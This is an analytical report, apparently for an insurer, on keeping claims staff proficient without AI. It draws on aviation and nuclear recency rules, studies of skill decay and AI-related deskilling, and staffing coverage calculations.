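| A way back after a lapse | 3 supervised takeoffs and landings with set maneuvers | A proficiency check, if the lapse is long | 40 directed hours with a plant tour and turnovers |
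| A periodic test | In separate airline rules | None while the pilot stays current | An operating test every year and a written examination in each program |
| A named person who certifies | Check pilot | Examiner, instructor or other approved person | Representative of the plant's owner |

The type of window affects how long someone can go without practice. Under the airline rule, no pilot can go more than 90 days without a landing and still fly. A reactor operator could in theory work seven shifts in the first week of January and the next seven in the last week of June, which would satisfy the count in both quarters despite a gap of more than five months. The instrument rule excludes the month of the flight from its six months, so six approaches on January 1 still count for a flight on July 31.

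A rolling window like the airline's is therefore safer, but someone has to check it every day. A quarterly window is easier to administer because everyone has the same deadline.

Employers have a reason to keep people current even where regaining a qualification takes little time. A reactor operator needs 40 hours to requalify, fewer than the 56 or 60 needed to stay current, but can't do the job independently until those hours are complete. To requalify a pilot, an airline needs a check pilot and perhaps an expensive simulator.

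### What airline pilots could still do without automation

The best-known study of which flying skills fade under automation, *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), builds on a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer. Pilots in that experiment learned to fly on instruments, stopped flying for four months and then took a test. They could still read the instruments and handle the controls, but were significantly worse at mental work such as recalling procedures and keeping track of their position.

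The 2014 study tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines. They averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, including 623 in the previous year. The researchers wanted to know what happened to people who kept doing the job while automation did part of it for them.

Each of the 16 pilots spent about five hours in a NASA simulator, flying into Memphis, an airport most of them didn't know. A copilot carried out their instructions but didn't point out mistakes. All the pilots had practiced flying by hand in their original training, but only two still practiced, even occasionally, with the autopilot off and without the flight director, a display that shows pilots how to move the controls. None practiced navigating by radio beacon without the flight management computer, which follows a route that the pilots enter in advance.

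#### Handling the controls

The pilots' manual control skills were mostly intact. As they neared the airport, pilots flying by hand left their course on 1 of 96 assignments. They were more than 10 knots off the assigned speed on 18 of 96 and more than 300 feet off the assigned altitude on 10 of 96. With the autopilot on, they were off by that much in speed on 4 of 48 assignments and in altitude on 1 of 48. These differences weren't statistically significant.

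Pilots flew less well by hand when they had to abandon a landing and climb away, a busy part of a flight. They missed 14 of 64 assigned speeds by more than 10 knots. Casner and colleagues called the overall result "rustiness" and thought some extra practice would help.

#### Navigating

Pilots did worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer. The table shows how often they made a significant error.

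| Task | Errors |
|---|---|
| Tuning the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Keeping to the assigned speed | 0 of 32 |
| Keeping to the assigned altitude | 5 of 32 |
| Setting the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Finding the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Flying the published heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

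Only one pilot completed the exercise without any of these errors. Almost everyone could still operate the old equipment, but they made errors because they didn't check the chart often enough, work out where they were and decide what to do next, all of which the computer normally did for them. Altitude errors averaged almost 4,700 feet because pilots read out an instruction to descend and then failed to follow it.

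#### Recognizing failures

The researchers then made instruments fail, after secretly switching off the system that would have warned the pilots. Either the pilot's own altimeter or heading indicator gave false readings while the others in the cockpit stayed correct. In a third test, every airspeed reading was wrong.

| Number of pilots, out of 16 | False altitude | False heading | False airspeed |
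|---|---|---|---|
| Remarked that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Strayed from the altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 12 | 6 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the problem | 13 | 9 | 15 |

Noticing the problem was easier than dealing with it. All five pilots who didn't check the other altimeters strayed from their altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times.

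Seven pilots reported at least some practice with puzzling readings in their airline's regular training, yet they did no better than the others. The researchers suggested that the training might cover only a few familiar failures. An insurer that repeats the same AI-off drill every year could have this problem too.

#### How far the results go

With 16 pilots, the rates are very imprecise. Seven errors in 16 attempts is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 70%. The study had no comparison group of pilots who had kept practicing. Nobody had tested the same pilots earlier in their careers, so the study relies on their own reports that they had once learned these skills well. Real flights would probably have fewer errors, since the copilot would speak up.

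About every two minutes, the researchers also asked pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. The researchers took this as a sign that pilots lose skill when they stop following what the automation does. That is plausible, but generally less attentive pilots might navigate worse even if they had lost no skill. With so few pilots, the correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

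The pilots had also spent about a quarter of their flying time in airplanes without a flight management computer. Casner and colleagues warned that their findings might not hold if future training emphasized basic flying less. An assessor who learned the job with AI may never have acquired the manual skill.

### Whether the rules count the skills that fade

The airline recency rule covers the kind of skill that held up best in the simulator. The three required takeoffs and landings give a pilot practice at handling the airplane, but they needn't involve navigating without a computer or working out which altimeter is wrong. All 16 pilots were flying for airlines, so they presumably met the rule, but seven still couldn't find the point at which to abandon a landing.

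The airline rule doesn't clearly require hand flying either, because its text doesn't mention the autopilot. The words "sole manipulator" in the general rule exclude help from another pilot, but that rule's requirement for takeoffs and landings doesn't mention the autopilot, and airline captains are exempt from it. The airline rule's published history goes back to 1978, and it was last amended in June 2024.

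Oddly, the airline rule requires pilots to practice an engine failure only if their currency has lapsed; those who stay current can satisfy it with three routine landings. Airlines must also meet separate requirements for training and checking, which provide further protection.

The instrument rule comes closer to exercising the skills that faded, because pilots must keep track of where they are during approaches and holding. But they can use modern electronics to do so, and the rule doesn't require them to practice with failed equipment. The rule's time window also seems generous, given that the 1971 experiment found a significant loss of mental skills after four months. A pilot could fly all six approaches in one week and stay current for more than four months without flying again.

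#### Shifts that automation mostly runs

A shift at a nuclear plant is an even looser measure of manual skill. An operator gets credit for a shift by holding a position that requires a license, carrying out its duties and being responsible for them. This definition doesn't require the operator to move a control, so someone could spend five 12-hour shifts watching a plant run steadily and remain current.

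The shifts are still useful because operators also need to know which pumps are under repair and what has changed since their last visit. The required plant tour after a lapse serves the same purpose. Requalification covers the rarer skills, including manual control and handling equipment failures. The insurer also needs both, because an assessor who can still price a damaged roof may not know this year's policy wording.

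#### The FAA's advice on manual flying

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, addressed manual flying more directly in its 2022 advisory circular 120-123, *Flightpath Management*. The circular, which is still active, covers manual flight, managing automated systems, pilot monitoring and controlling an airplane's energy. It offers "guidance and recommended practices" to airlines and training centers, so an airline can choose another way to meet the rules.

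According to the FAA, binding regulations require airlines to provide training in all four topics, and the circular helps them design it. An airline must train its pilots in manual flight, but the recency rule doesn't require a pilot to have turned off the autopilot in the past 90 days.

### New rules for more automated reactors

US nuclear rules are moving away from fixed shift counts. The NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) describes three projects: a new Part 53 for advanced reactors, a new Part 57 for microreactors, and a revision of Part 55, which contains the shift counts and requalification rules for existing plants. The NRC expects Part 53 to give companies more flexibility in building and running plants. Part 53 was in the federal code by May 2026, according to CustomsMobile's copy.

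Part 53 doesn't specify how many shifts operators must work. Each plant writes its own proficiency program, which must include a way for operators who lapse to regain proficiency, and the NRC approves the program as part of the plant's license. For plants that rely on operators to help limit an accident, the stated aim is to maintain both "proficiency with on-shift duties and familiarity with plant status".

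Operators at these plants must take a complete requalification examination at least every 24 months. Anyone who fails or misses it comes off duty until they complete any necessary retraining and pass a retake. The older rule lets the NRC decide whether to require additional training before someone returns.

The rules are lighter for designs that can limit an accident without human action. A general license covers everyone in the relevant operator jobs who follows its conditions, so operators don't apply for individual licenses. Each plant proposes how often to examine them. They still have to practice with the controls, in the plant or a simulator, and be able to start a reactor shutdown from where they work. Every year, the plant sends the NRC a list of these operators with any additions and departures.

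This division also makes sense for an insurer, which can require less manual practice for functions that can stop safely, such as quotes for comparison websites, than for claims assessment. Part 53 also requires each plant to document which safety functions it assigns to people, automation and the design itself. An insurer could add equivalent information to its map of AI dependencies.

Existing reactors may get more flexible rules as well. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that in September the NRC proposed a broad set of changes, including more flexibility for licensing control-room staff. The summary of the changes doesn't mention shift counts or requalification. PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors* gives November 9, 2026 as the deadline for comments on what appears to be the same proposal. If the shift counts change, the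 NRC could replace them with a better measure of manual skill or let each plant choose its own.

### A recency rule for office work

Most parts of these rules would work in a claims department. The important choice is the countable act. If the insurer counted settled claims, an assessor could stay current by approving hundreds of the AI's proposals. It should count only claims that the assessor worked through without AI, and include some that test judgment. A first version might look like this:

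- **Act:** The assessor assesses 20 claims without AI. At least five are complicated, and three contain planted problems, such as a repair bill that doesn't match the photographs.
- **Window:** All 20 fall within the past 90 days.
- **Way back:** After a short lapse, the assessor makes up the missing claims while a current assessor checks every decision. After more than six months, they take the full test again.
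- **Test:** Once a year, the assessor works through old claims they haven't seen before. The AI stops partway through the day, so they have to take over half-finished files.
- **Certifier:** A named senior assessor from another team signs the result, and has to stay current too.

The planted problems address the weakness the simulator study found, and the sudden switch in the annual test follows the goggles rule. The insurer could also copy that rule's two windows by requiring more recent practice for the largest payments. The figures of 20 claims and 90 days are guesses, which the insurer could check by comparing the error rates of assessors who last practiced one, three and six months ago.

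#### When practice needs a simulator

Claims assessors can do most of their practice on old claims with agreed settlements, without anything like a flight simulator. Casner and colleagues likewise pointed to evidence that ordinary computer-based simulators can help pilots maintain their mental skills.

The old claims used for practice need some upkeep. A plant simulator that applicants for a reactor operator's license practice on has to match the reactor's most recent load of fuel, and the owner has to keep testing it and correcting any differences from the plant. The insurer should similarly update the prices and policy wording in its practice claims, and check that the agreed settlements are still right.

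Static files can't reproduce office work that changes in response to what people do. An assessor negotiating with an angry customer needs someone to play the customer, and staff who run payments by hand need a test system that rejects a wrong account number. Rare events also need a simulation. The insurer can't wait for a major flood to find out whether people can handle one, but it could replay the claims from a past flood at the speed they arrived.

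#### What a regulator adds

An insurer can write all five parts of the rule itself, but it can also ignore or change them. If half its assessors lapsed during a busy summer, managers could extend the window to 120 days and report that everyone was current, which an airline can't do.

A representative of the plant's owner signs the certificate for reactor operators too, so having the employer sign isn't necessarily the weak point. But the NRC can give the requalification tests itself, inspect the plant's records and revoke a license over a material false statement. Deliberately breaking the rules on examinations can also be a crime. Insurers face no equivalent oversight of manual claims work, so one insurer's certificate may mean much less than another's.

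Part 53 suggests a compromise in which a company designs its own program and a regulator approves it and sees the examination results. This would suit insurers better than a national rule of 20 claims, since their work varies. Until a regulator adopts this approach, an insurer could at least have its claims software block lapsed assessors from approving manual payments on their own.

Such a block needs an exception for a real loss of AI, when the insurer may be short of assessors. Part 53 lets a plant depart from its license conditions in an emergency if public safety requires it immediately, but a senior or generally licensed operator must approve the action first. The insurer could likewise let lapsed assessors work if a current assessor approves each payment.

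## Counting the people certified to perform each function

A recency rule settles which assessors may work without AI, but the insurer also has to know whether it has enough of them. Certified headcount can't answer that by itself, because it includes people who are out of practice or away. The insurer therefore calculates a coverage ratio for each function:

coverage = certified people who are in practice and available ÷ people needed on duty to hold the minimum service level

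### From 70 former assessors to 24 on duty

An assessor working without AI handles about 15 claims a day, so the minimum of 600 claims needs 40 people on duty. The insurer still employs 70 people who used to assess claims by hand, but only 45 of them are certified, and only 30 of those have practiced recently enough to satisfy the recency rule. Because of holidays, illness and other duties, about 80% of those 30 can work on a given day.

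| Whom the insurer counts | People | Share of the 40 needed |
|---|---|---|
| Former assessors it still employs | 70 | 175% |
| Those with a certificate | 45 | 113% |
| Those with a certificate and recent practice | 30 | 75% |
| Those who can also work on a given day | 24 | 60% |

Coverage is 60%, because 24 people can assess 360 of the 600 claims the insurer needs to assess each day. This undermines the insurer's estimate that it could reach manual operation in 24 hours, which assumed that enough assessors would turn up. However quickly IT staff restore the tools, 24 people can't assess 600 claims a day. The small live drill wouldn't reveal the shortage, because its target is 60 claims a day, which four assessors can manage.

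The insurer needs 50 people to average 40 on duty at 80% availability. If people are absent independently of each other, a staff of 50 would fall short of 40 on about four days in ten, and the insurer would need 56 to have at least 40 on duty on 95% of days. Absences bunch together in August and in flu season, so the real number is probably higher.

The ratio also depends on how long the AI is unavailable and why. If the interruption lasts for weeks and everyone works five days out of seven, 30 people can fill at most about 21 places a day, or about 54% of the 40 needed. If the insurer no longer trusts the AI, the extra checking cuts each assessor's output to 12 claims a day. Meeting the minimum then takes 50 people, so the 24 on duty provide only 48% coverage.

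### Why an average hides the shortage

Suppose the insurer works out the same ratio for four of its critical functions.

| Function | Needed on duty | In practice and available | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 20 | 44 | 220% |
| Premium collection | 8 | 12 | 150% |
| Claims assessment | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Underwriting | 12 | 4 | 33% |

The insurer can't hold the minimum in claims or underwriting, even though its four ratios average 116% and it has 84 people for 80 places in total. The spare people in customer service can't fill those gaps unless they can also do claims or underwriting work. Capping each ratio at 100% before averaging gives 73%, which is less misleading but still doesn't show how short of staff underwriting is. The insurer should report its weakest function first, at 33%, and say how many functions are below 100%.

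#### People counted twice

Suppose all four underwriters are also among the 24 available assessors. Each ratio is correct on its own, but if both functions lose their AI on the same day, the insurer has 24 people for 52 positions. Keeping the four in underwriting leaves 20 assessors, who can process 300 claims a day.

Hall's theorem, a result in mathematics, gives an exact test for this problem. The insurer can staff all its functions at once if and only if, for every possible group of functions, the number of available people certified for at least one of them is no smaller than the total number the group needs. Ten critical functions make 1,023 groups, which a short program can check easily. The test also shows which people to cross-train. For example, certifying ten customer service staff as assessors would do more good than certifying ten underwriters for that role.

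#### Supervisors and trainers

The 40 people in the calculation all assess claims. Somebody also has to check samples of their work, approve large payments and retrain colleagues, and the best assessors usually do this. If three of the 24 spend the day checking other people's decisions, output drops from 360 claims to 315. The insurer should therefore report its supervisors and trainers separately and leave them out of the ratio.

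Managers can easily miss a shortage while supervisors are filling the gaps. In 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia eliminated 45 jobs in customer service on the grounds that fewer calls were coming in thanks to an AI voice bot. But *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the bank was offering staff overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The bank reversed the cuts and admitted its assessment had been flawed.

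### How fast skills fade without practice

The insurer's 90-day window is a guess, but researchers have measured how skills fade without practice. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) describes an influential 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, which combined 189 results from 53 articles. Performance barely changed within a day of training but fell by 1.4 standard deviations after a year or more without practice. A drop that large would take an average performer down to the level of the weakest 8% of a freshly trained group. However, only 2% of the results covered gaps of more than a year, so the estimate rests on about four data points.

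*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) uses far more evidence, 1,344 results from 457 reports. It treats time as continuous instead of sorting it into broad bands, so it can estimate a monthly rate of decay. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month and speed by 0.06. People lost half their training gains after about 6.5 months for accuracy and 13 months for speed.

If accuracy declines at a steady rate, an assessor would lose about 23% of the accuracy gained in training after three months without practice. This loss would be hard to detect from the number of claims processed, because speed declines less than accuracy. An assessor who has been away for half a year might still process close to 15 claims a day but get more of them wrong.

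These rates come from skills with a physical component, whereas most of an assessor's work is judgment, so office skills could well fade faster. Tatel notes that older reviews found that people forget facts sooner than they lose practical skills, and an assessor needs to know many facts about prices and policies.

Results also vary widely between tasks. *The Doing* (Gawron, 2019) reviews decades of mostly military and aviation studies. In one, 200 soldiers did 18 to 26% worse on a performance test six weeks after basic training. In another, people who had learned to run a painting process with 83 steps showed no significant loss after 70 days. According to one review Gawron cites, the organization of a task matters more than whether it involves procedures or continuous control. So a clear written procedure might slow the loss of skill as well as help people when they have to do the task.

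The most consistent finding in Gawron's review is that people who reach a higher standard in training perform better after a break. The amount they lose seems to depend mainly on the length of the break. If a long gap lowers every assessor's rate by three claims a day, someone who qualified at 18 claims a day comes back at 15, while someone who qualified at 15 comes back at 12. This is a good reason to set the pass mark above the rate the insurer needs.

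### What happens when AI does part of the work

Most of the insurer's former assessors still work on claims, reviewing what the AI proposes. This may preserve some of their skill or give them a false sense of still having it. The closest evidence comes from endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera for growths that could become cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on their screens.

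Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, summarizes a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues that caused much of the current concern. Four centers introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021, and their doctors then used it in some examinations but not others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the introduction with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 examinations.

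A loss of a fifth of detections within three months would be alarming, but the design can't show that AI caused it. The patients before and after differed in sex and in how often they were sedated. The researchers adjusted for some differences and still found a drop, but other differences may remain. They also didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) calls the result a signal from a single study and concludes that such evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting the effect is.

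A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI, and measured the share that found a growth of at least 5 millimeters.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
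| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment, neither group differed significantly between the first and last periods. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies had different results because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The loss may therefore be temporary. If so, the insurer's assessors could recover their skills during a long interruption, but for the first few days they would be in the same position as the Polish doctors.

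The Norwegian result also doesn't rule out a decline almost as large as the Polish one, because the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The averages also hide individual changes. Among the experienced doctors, three found fewer growths after using AI, including one who went from 36% to 28%, and three found more, including one who went from 14% to 28%. Some of this variation is chance, but an insurer that tested a few assessors and applied the average to everyone could be badly wrong about particular people.

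In both endoscopy studies, the doctors still steered the camera and searched the screen themselves. A claims assessor who approves a proposed payment skips most of the reasoning behind it, so the endoscopy results may understate the risk in claims work.

An experiment with essay writing comes closer to that kind of delegation. According to *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, people who relied on a language model remembered less of their own essays and continued to underperform when they later had to write without it. But writing an essay for an experiment is different from doing a job one has held for ten years, and by the paper's own account, several of the findings it cites on skill loss are preprints or correlational. I'd expect assessors to underperform without AI too, but the insurer won't know by how much until it tests its own people.

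### Skills that nobody learned

A lapsed assessor needs to recover a skill that someone who joined after the AI arrived may never have had, so the two need different training. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, an opinion paper on medicine, makes this distinction and suggests that overreliance may be especially harmful for early-career doctors, who could fail to learn essential skills.

Rohde (2026) explains in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* how an organization could get into this position without noticing. AI output looks good, so managers conclude that they have replaced the underlying ability and hire fewer beginners. The experienced staff can still handle whatever the AI gets wrong, so nothing seems wrong until they leave. The paper is conceptual and starts from software development, so it describes a plausible mechanism but doesn't measure how common it is.

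The insurer can check for it by comparing expected retirements with new certifications. Of the 30 assessors in practice, nine expect to retire within five years, and in the past year the insurer certified nobody who had joined after the AI arrived. To stay at 30, it would need to train about two of these newer employees a year.

The insurer should count newcomers only if they have passed the test without AI. Illingworth reports that IBM plans to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States, even though its AI agent answers 94% of employees' personnel questions. If new staff handle only the 6% that the agent passes on, they will get good practice with difficult cases but may never learn the routine ones, which would be most of the work if the AI were lost.

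AI can also help people learn. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more growths while using it and showed no significant loss afterward, although each had done at least 100 examinations before the trial. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared endoscopists who had trained with AI from the start to others who had trained conventionally, and the AI-trained doctors later did better on quality measures. The study included only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could account for the difference. The insurer could still let beginners use AI if they assess each claim before seeing the AI's proposal.

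### Retraining and rehiring as a reserve

The 15 certified assessors who have lapsed don't count toward coverage, but they are still useful because relearning is normally much faster than learning. Gawron cites a review that found people usually regained their former standard in fewer than half the original number of practice trials. In a 1971 study, commercial pilots who had lost proficiency needed 25 minutes of ground instruction and 1.5 hours of flying to regain it. Private pilots needed 50 minutes and 2.5 hours.

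Those figures don't translate directly into days at a claims desk, and some people would need much longer. Tatel cites a study in which only 5% of medical students could pass a first-aid and life-support assessment two years after certifying. The insurer can get its own figure cheaply by retraining five lapsed assessors and timing how long each takes to reach 15 claims a day with an acceptable error rate.

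Suppose retraining takes a week and requires one trainer for every five people. Retraining 15 assessors would take three of the 24 working assessors off claims for five days, so the insurer would process 225 fewer claims. Once the 15 return, an average of 12 are at work each day and together process 180 claims, which makes up the shortfall in less than two days. The insurer should therefore start retraining at once in any interruption that could last more than about a week.

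Whether regular practice is necessary may depend on how much notice an organization has. Gawron mentions a 1973 survey of Army aviators that suggested excusing pilots from flying and giving them refresher training later would produce better pilots for less money. The same could be true of an insurer with months to prepare for a planned exit. In a sudden outage, as *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* points out, the time spent relearning is itself the failure. The insurer's impact tolerance for claims is 48 hours, so people who need a week to relearn the work can't prevent a breach.

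A table of reserves shows the delays. Its times are guesses, and it does not account for the trainers' absence. It is also based on the assumption that 15 of the 25 uncertified former assessors would pass.

| Source of staff | People | Ready after | Total on duty | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified and in practice | 30 | At once | 24 | 60% |
| Certified but lapsed | 15 | 1 week | 36 | 90% |
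| Former assessors who pass after retraining | 15 | 3 weeks | 48 | 120% |
| Retired assessors who agree to return | 10 | 5 weeks | 56 | 140% |

The insurer would reach its minimum after three weeks. If it reported only the last row, it would appear to have more than enough people.

#### What Ford's "gray beards" show

Ford is the best-known case of a company bringing back experienced people after relying too much on automation. It hired 350 engineers over three years, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers*. Many were former employees and others came from suppliers. Illingworth writes that Ford put the engineers back on quality work in June 2026, but that is when the story became news.

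Not all of the specialists Ford added were new hires. Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short* quotes a statement in which Ford said it had added more than 350 "through internal promotions or new talent". Fox Business' *Ford rehires experienced engineers after AI misses the mark* puts the number at about 300 for the vehicle engineering division alone. The number who had left Ford and come back is therefore smaller than 350, but none of these accounts gives it.

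AI was only one reason Ford was short of experienced staff. Carscoops traces the shortage to a 2019 restructuring that cut 7,000 jobs. Ford also still uses AI. Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers*, reports that the veterans Ford hired run weekly design reviews, train junior staff and improve the AI tools, while an AI vision system checks parts in 33 plants.

Ford rose from 10th to first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's 2026 survey of new-car quality. But the survey covers only the first three months of ownership, and Ford remains the most recalled carmaker in America. The company also made other changes, such as longer testing, that may have contributed to the improvement. The pace of hiring is more useful to the insurer. Ford added 350 people over three years, or about ten a month, even though it is one of the world's largest carmakers and had money,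 a famous name and plenty of former employees to call.

Such reversals may be fairly common. Illingworth cites a survey by the recruitment company Robert Half in which 32% of US hiring managers said they had rehired for a role they cut because of AI. The new hire may not be the person who left, and someone from outside would first have to learn the insurer's policies and systems.

### What a certificate should rest on

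All these figures depend on what the insurer means by "certified". It could certify an assessor based on hours of practice, a supervisor's judgment or a work sample, in which the assessor works through claims without AI and someone marks the results.

Hours are the easiest to record, but they show only that someone had a chance to stay good at the job. A 1967 study in Gawron's review compared military pilots who flew as part of their duties with those who flew only to maintain proficiency. The proficiency flyers had more deficiencies, and those who had flown that way for two years or more had the most. An assessor who hurries through 20 easy claims each quarter to satisfy the rule might decline in the same way.

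Supervisors notice things that a test can miss, such as whether an assessor stays calm with a distressed customer or asks for help in time. But they mostly see work done with AI. If the model catches an assessor's mistakes before anyone else reads the file, a good record may reflect the model's ability more than the assessor's.

People's assessments of their own skill are no better. In a 1973 study of private and commercial pilots that Gawron describes, neither the pilots' ratings of their own skill nor their scores on written quizzes were related to how well they flew. Rohde cites a 2025 trial by METR, an organization that evaluates AI, in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the trial is still a reason not to rely on people's impressions of how AI affects their work.

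That leaves the work sample as the main basis, provided it is long enough. Suppose a good assessor gets 5% of claims wrong and a weak one gets 15%.

| Test | Chance that the good assessor fails | Chance that the weak assessor passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 claims, at most 1 wrong | 26% | 18% |
| 60 claims, at most 5 wrong | 8% | 10% |

A test of 20 claims takes little more than a day but misclassifies too many people. Sixty claims would take four days, which is a lot to ask of 45 people every year. The insurer can avoid most of that testing by marking the claims that assessors already do under the recency rule. At 20 claims every 90 days, that gives about 80 marked claims per assessor each year, so the annual test can be shorter.

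Hours are still useful because the recency rule keeps people in practice between tests. Supervisors who see a problem should be able to suspend a certificate and order a retest. But they shouldn't be able to certify someone who has failed the work sample, especially when the department is short of assessors and a few more certificates would bring coverage to 100%.

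## Setting a baseline and following the measures over years

The insurer's coverage of 60% in claims assessment could be part of a recovery or of a long decline. To find out which, the insurer needs to compare later values of the measure with a baseline, the first recorded value. But it never tested its assessors before it adopted AI, so it has to reconstruct the baseline from whatever evidence remains.

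### Reconstructing a baseline

Suppose the insurer's old payroll and claims records show 133 assessors handling 2,000 claims a day, or about 15 each. This is good evidence of what the department could once do, but it probably overstates what the same number of today's staff could do. The old assessors practiced all day, and some of the best may have left. The records also don't show how many claims the assessors got wrong. In the other direction, better ordinary software may now save time that assessors used to spend typing.

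A first drill measures the people and tools the insurer has now, so it misses any decline that has already happened. If assessors have already lost a third of their speed, the drill sets the baseline at that lower level, and a team that stays there for ten years will seem to have lost nothing. The second drill will probably go better than the first because staff know where the forms are. The insurer can reduce this effect by running two or three drills close together and using the last as the baseline.

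The insurer may also own a small branch that still assesses claims by hand. Comparing that branch with the rest of the company each year removes the effect of changes common to both, such as a stormy winter or rising repair costs. But the branch probably has a reason for not using AI, such as unusual claims, so its staff may always have worked differently. Records from before the AI arrived can show whether they did. If the branch was already 10% faster then, a 10% gap today isn't a sign of lost skill.

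Even following the same people can mislead if their shares of the work or the cases they handle change. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial by Pedersen and colleagues, the seven less experienced doctors found growths in 31.9% of examinations before using AI and 36.3% afterward. But the doctors who found the fewest growths did very few examinations in the last period. If each doctor had done the same share as before, the later figure would have been about 30%, slightly lower than at the start. The share of patients with inflammatory bowel disease, in whom these doctors found growths less often, also fell from 26% to 15%.

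The insurer should therefore compare the same assessors on the same kinds of claims. It could, for example, set aside a few hundred old claims, keep them out of all training, and use some of them in each year's test.

### Fixed and current lists

In year one, the insurer has tested manual procedures for 8 of its 40 functions. By year five, only 6 of the original 40 have a tested procedure, and the insurer has added 20 fully automated functions that nobody has tried to run by hand.

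| List of functions | Year one | Year five |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed: the original 40 | 8 of 40, 20% | 6 of 40, 15% |
| Current: everything the insurer does | 8 of 40, 20% | 6 of 60, 10% |

The fixed list shows whether the insurer has kept up the manual procedures it once had. It hasn't, since two of the eight have lapsed. The current list is better for measuring how much of today's business could continue without AI. That share would have fallen to 13% even if all eight procedures had been kept up, because the business grew in areas that people can't cover.

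The insurer needs to report both the fixed list and the current list. If it reports only the fixed list, a manager can add automated functions for years without affecting the figure. Reporting the fixed list as well as the current one keeps a manager from blaming growth for a decline caused by lost skills. The current list should include the 20 new functions, since leaving them out would inflate the share.

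The fixed list also becomes outdated as the business changes. If the insurer stops selling travel insurance, it should remove that function from both years' figures and say so, because otherwise closing a product line would look like losing a skill. After twenty years, the insurer might no longer perform most of the functions on the list. It could keep the list relevant by starting a new one every five years, and keep the results comparable by reporting the old and new lists together for one year.

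#### Changed definitions

Suppose that in year three the insurer requires teams to hold the minimum service level for five days instead of two. Seven functions pass under the old rule and four under the new one. Without both figures, the drop from seven to four would look like a sudden loss of capability.

Multiplying all the earlier results by 4/7 to make one continuous series is too unreliable, because the ratio comes from such small numbers. It is better to keep the raw record of each drill, including hourly output, errors and who took part, so that the insurer can rescore old drills under the new rule if they lasted long enough. If they didn't, the chart should show a break.

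As an organization grows, a fixed minimum for counting operations as resumed becomes a smaller share of its normal workload. The insurer's minimum of 600 claims a day is 30% of its normal volume at baseline. If it receives 3,000 claims a day in year five, 600 will be 20%, and keeping the minimum at 30% would require 900. The insurer should time how long the team takes to reach both 600 and 900 claims a day.

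#### Small numbers of drills

A fall from eight tested functions to six may be due to chance. If each of eight procedures has a 90% chance of passing its yearly drill, and staff have no time to repeat failed drills, two or more will fail in about 19% of years even though nothing has changed.

Time to manual operation is just as hard to track. The insurer's five drills averaged 24 hours but ranged from 18 to 38. If the next five vary as much, their average would have to reach about 36 hours before the insurer could be reasonably confident that the changeover had become slower.

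Everyday practice produces far more data than the drills. Thirty assessors who each complete 80 marked claims a year produce 2,400 results annually, enough to notice a rise in the error rate from 5% to a little over 6%. The insurer is therefore likely to detect a decline in skill from the marked claims years before it could from the drills.

### The Santander protocol

Trends show what has already happened, while a bank's research group has tried to project the risk forward. *When Not to Automate*, a July 2026 protocol from Santander AI Lab, gives each role a score for lost resilience, from 0 to 1:

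resilience risk = 0.35 × recovery + 0.35 × adversarial + 0.30 × correlation

The recovery part is the score for manual backup and tolerable downtime, rescaled from 0 to 1. The adversarial part depends on whether the role catches new kinds of threat and how many cases it passes to a human. The correlation part is the number of automated systems that depend on the role, divided by five and capped at 1. A firm keeps people in any role that scores 0.70 or more. For example, sorting out production failures in computer systems scores 0.82 because there is no manual backup, the firm can tolerate only an hour of downtime, and five other systems depend on it.

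The lab's own experts agreed on the weights in early 2026. The paper describes the weights as "an expert configuration, not a derived constant" and predicts that other industries will choose different ones. A study comparing the protocol with past automation decisions is underway but has no results yet.

Some of the scoring is questionable. After rescaling, losing the manual backup adds only 0.10 to a role's score, whatever the other answers are. A role whose staff catch new kinds of threat also gets a lower risk score than one whose staff don't. This seems backward, because a firm would miss those people most.

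#### The share of automated work

The protocol's measure of automation debt weights each task by the time it takes:

automated share = minutes spent on automated tasks ÷ minutes spent on all tasks

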